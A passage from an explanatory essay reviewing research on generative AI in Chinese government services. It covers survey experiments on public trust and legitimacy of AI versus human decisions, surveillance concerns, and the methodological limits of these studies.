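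Meng and Wu describe much of the mechanism behind CSET's worry, a state that sees society in more detail, predicts trouble and acts before it happens. They also report that SyRI caused public fear partly because it was a form of surveillance. But they don't apply this point to Chinese hotlines, discuss the suppression of protest or respond to CSET.

Officials may also be watched more closely. According to *人工智能治理：现代官僚制的支配权革命* ("AI governance: a revolution in the power of domination in modern bureaucracy", 2024), also not by Meng, AI creates a system of seamless, uninterrupted surveillance in which inspection and discipline gradually replace command and obedience. In the hotline centre, the software could record every draft an operator changes and how long each change takes. Meng and Wu count better performance assessment and accountability among the benefits of enablement. They don't consider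 that an operator under such scrutiny may find it safer to approve the machine's answer than to correct it.

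## What his studies measured

Meng and Wu admit that their account of algorithms in government is mostly argument. In 2026, Meng published three empirical papers with other colleagues. One is an experiment on AI-assisted decisions and popular legitimacy, meaning the public's acceptance that a government or a decision is rightful. Another compares how elites and the public see digital governance, and the third is about classifying historical documents with language models. Meng's Tsinghua University profile lists the papers' titles, co-authors and journals but not their samples, procedures or results, so it doesn't show what they found. Other researchers have run similar experiments, mostly in China, and published detailed results.

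### Legitimation and compensation

Zhang, Cao and Meng's "Digital legitimation and compensation" appeared in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*. Its subtitle describes an experimental study of "AI-assisted decision-making", which suggests that a person still takes part in the decision. The subtitle doesn't specify generative AI. A program that scores subsidy applicants and a language model that drafts refusal letters both assist officials, but people may react to them quite differently.

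Legitimation normally means getting people to accept a government or its decisions as rightful. "Compensation" is harder to interpret from the title. AI might compensate for a weakness in government, for example if residents who distrust local officials accept a decision more readily because a machine took part. Or the government might have to compensate for acceptance it loses by using AI, perhaps by letting people appeal to a human. On the first reading, a city would gain most from AI where people trust its officials least, while on the second it should add human safeguards before using AI there.

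*Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats*, which reports three survey experiments with 1,135 participants in China, bears on the second possibility. Accountability mattered most to legitimacy when an AI decision caused citizens a loss, and effectiveness mattered more when the outcome was good for them. If that holds for real services, high average approval could hide an accountability gap, because most applicants get their permit and are glad it came quickly, and only the few whom the system refuses run into the gap.

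### Elites, the public and old documents

"Consensus vs divide", by Zhang, Wang and Meng in the *Journal of Chinese Governance*, concerns digital governance, which is much broader than generative AI. "Elites" could mean officials, business leaders or scholars, and these groups have different reasons to like digital government. A hotline manager may welcome a chatbot that shortens the queue, even if residents find that it never solves their problems.

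The public may also be divided. *The decision-making by citizens* (2024) reports that people contact government less when an AI responds, and that young, highly educated people are the least likely to contact an AI responder. This reverses the usual digital divide, and comparing elites with everyone else would not show this difference within the public.

Of the three papers, only the third, by Meng and Su Yuxuan, mentions large language models in its title. It covers organising historical political documents as structured data and labelling them automatically. In such work, researchers typically give a model a document and a list of categories, and the model returns a label. They can check its labels by having experts label a sample without seeing the model's answers. A single accuracy rate may still mislead. If 90% of the documents are routine orders, a model that labels everything a routine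 order will be 90% accurate but will identify none of the other documents.

The documents were labeled for research rather than administration, so a wrong label may distort a historian's conclusions but won't cost anyone a benefit. Cities use similar methods to sort hotline complaints, but a good score on archival documents wouldn't show that a model can sort a rambling phone call in dialect.

### Whom people trust at the hospital and the tax office

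The most useful comparison for the legitimacy experiment is He Siqi and Liu Bingsheng's 2025 paper, *公民更信任公共部门中的“人”还是“人工智能”* ("Do citizens trust 'people' or 'AI' more in the public sector?"). They recruited 1,040 people through an online survey platform and randomly gave each one of eight short scenes to read. In each scene, the respondent was at a public hospital or a tax office, dealt with a human or a "virtual" AI, and either asked a general question or received a decision. The hospital decision was a diagnosis and a prescription, and the tax office decision was an inspection finding on whether the respondent had broken the rules. After at least 20 seconds with the text, respondents rated their trust in the doctor or inspector from 1 to 10.

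He and Liu had expected people to trust AI more than humans, but trust in AI was 0.65 points lower (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.82). The gap is nearly half a standard deviation, based on the variation their statistical model leaves unexplained, which is a clear preference for humans but not a complete rejection of AI.

In their abstract, He and Liu say that people trust humans more where life and safety are at stake, but that there is no significant difference where money is. Their detailed comparisons are less tidy:

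| | Asking a question | Receiving a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Public hospital | Human trusted more | Human trusted more |
| Tax office | Human trusted more | No significant difference |

People trusted a human more than a machine even for a simple tax question, the scenario closest to using a government chatbot. The gap disappeared only when the inspector was checking the respondent's own taxes. So these results give little support to the common idea that people accept machines for simple enquiries but want humans for serious decisions.

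He and Liu explain the difference between the hospital and the tax office with the theory of taboo trade-offs, which holds that people resist weighing things like life against money. But doctors and tax inspectors differ in other ways. A doctor's job is to help the patient, while an inspector may impose a penalty, and some taxpayers may prefer a machine that can't bear a grudge or expect a favour. The experiment included only one hospital and one tax office, so it can't separate these explanations. He and Liu recommend testing more settings.

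The AI in He and Liu's scenes also acts alone, while Zhang, Cao and Meng study AI that assists. The outcomes differ too, with one study measuring trust and the other legitimacy. A taxpayer may distrust an inspector and still accept that the tax office has the right to collect the money. The gap of 0.65 points therefore doesn't measure the effect of AI on legitimacy. It also isn't specific to generative AI, because He and Liu mention ChatGPT in their introduction but don't specify in their scenes what kind of AI the respondent is dealing with.

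### How much of the work, and how much of the blame

Most government systems combine people and software, so a choice between the two is somewhat artificial. In the same journal issue, Wang Ge, Xiang Li and Zhang Zhejun (2025), in *算法特征披露何以影响公众决策偏好* ("How disclosing an algorithm's features affects public preferences"), studied combinations of the two. They asked 1,356 people aged 18 to 59 to make three choices, each between two imaginary versions of an online medical service. The versions varied at random, within some limits, in how much of the work the AI did, how much of the responsibility it bore, which stage it worked on and how satisfied users were. This let the researchers estimate how each feature changed the chance that people would pick a version.

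People were 10 percentage points more likely to choose a service in which AI did a quarter of the work than one in which doctors did everything. When AI did half, there was no clear difference. People were 14 points less likely to choose the service when AI did three quarters of the work, and 23 points less likely when it did all of it. High satisfaction among users made people 11 points more likely to choose a service, about half the size of the drop when AI did all the work.

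Responsibility followed a similar pattern. Assigning the AI a quarter of the responsibility made people 8 points more likely to choose the service, but assigning it all of the responsibility made them 16 points less likely. Software can't pay damages or be fired, so some respondents may have read "the AI bears 100%" as meaning that nobody is responsible.

These results fit the "supportive" role that the October 2025 guidelines give to models, but the percentages are hard to apply. If a model drafts every hotline reply and an operator approves each one in three seconds, the city could say the AI does a quarter of the work or nearly all of it.

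Other experiments also find a preference for humans over AI. In *From comparison to collaboration*, Xiao Yiming and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in China, with 611 and 894 participants, who found human decisions more acceptable than AI ones. In an experiment reported in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that citizens saw humans as more legitimate than AI systems in the role of holding others to account for AI-supported decisions. The guidelines let departments use several models to check one another's output. This may catch errors, but citizens may not regard it as proper supervision.

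Very little of this evidence separates language models from other AI. *The decision-making by citizens* does so only partly. It distinguishes responders that follow fixed rules from ones that learn, and finds that those that learn discourage contact more, but many older systems learn as well as language models. Liu, Chu and colleagues (2026) make the comparison directly in *How Do Government Chatbots With and Without Deployed Generative AI Influence...*, but they measure people's willingness to take part in politics through official channels, not whether people trust an answer or accept a decision.

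### From an imagined scene to a real service

Meng and Liu's respondents did not face real consequences, such as a wrong tax bill or an inspector who didn't come. A survey can show whether people would trust a chatbot's answer about a food-stall licence, but not whether the answer is correct. If the chatbot often gives the wrong fee, more trust does harm because fewer people check the answer.

People who answer online surveys also differ from those who depend on public services. About 58% of He and Liu's respondents had at least a bachelor's degree and only 2% were over 60, a bias He and Liu acknowledge. Elderly people who call a hotline in dialect are hardly represented. Wang Ge and colleagues used quotas for age, sex and region, but left out everyone over 59.

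He and Liu found that respondents who often encountered AI in daily life trusted the AI doctor or inspector 0.85 points more than other respondents did. Familiarity may have increased their trust, or people who already like AI may use it more. Margalit and Raviv avoided this problem by randomly giving more than 1,500 American workers a human or an AI "boss". The experience affected how they did their jobs but not their views on AI in public decisions. Information about the technology did change those views.

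What a survey tells people about a system can strongly affect their answers. Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, found in five countries, including Russia, Germany and the United States, that people support digital governance less when they know the government could misuse it. They note that earlier research found the same in China. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, used two experiments with more than 2,000 respondents to study how people in China react to surveillance when they are aware that the state aims to use it for control. He and Liu's scenes describe a helpful or dutiful AI and don't mention what else the state might do with the data. People could react much less favourably to a hotline that also passes callers' names to the police.

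It is also unclear how closely such scenes resemble what Chinese agencies do. Wang (2026) writes in *China*, a survey of the country's law on automated administration, that agencies already automate some decisions, but that nobody has systematically studied how widely they do so.

Some of Meng's earlier work suggests a more direct method. In 2021 he, Zhao Jinxu and Zheng Zhaoyou published what they called a policy experiment on whether a Beijing reform of relations between departments and local units made government more responsive. A city could test a language model in a similar way by introducing it first at randomly chosen hotline centres. Researchers could then compare how often centres with and without the model gave a wrong answer, sent a case to the wrong office or heard from the same resident again.

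### Support that people may not state freely

Legitimacy is harder to measure than satisfaction with a chatbot, especially in China, where people may worry about who will see a critical answer. Researchers still ask about it, as Fu, Xu and Zhang (2025) did in *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy*. They used a survey experiment with urban Chinese residents to test whether legality alone, without legal limits on the party leadership's power, makes institutions seem legitimate.

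Random assignment deals with part of the problem. If caution adds two points to everyone's rating, the difference between the groups stays the same. But ratings that are already close to the top of the scale leave little room for a difference to appear. Caution may also vary between groups. People may feel freer to criticise a machine than an official, in which case some of the apparent preference for humans is politeness or fear. For He and Liu's tax inspection, where human and machine tied, that would mean people actually preferred the machine, but the data can't show whether they did.

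Meng and Ji Chengyuan used a list experiment, a technique for asking sensitive questions, in a 2016 study of the internet and political participation. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see, say, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The others see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the city government". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, and usually no individual has revealed an opinion. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, so the method needs many more respondents.

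*Power in the Loop*, a conference paper from August 2026, examines how human involvement affects the legitimacy of an algorithm's decisions under authoritarian rule. Its case is China's Health Code, the system that governed people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic. It defines legitimacy by people's willingness to express discontent with a decision. This is closer to behaviour than a rating of trust, but people may stay silent because they accept the decision or because they think complaining is useless or dangerous. Hotline records are ambiguous in the same way, since a fall in complaints after a city installs a language model could mean that the service has improved or that residents have given up calling.
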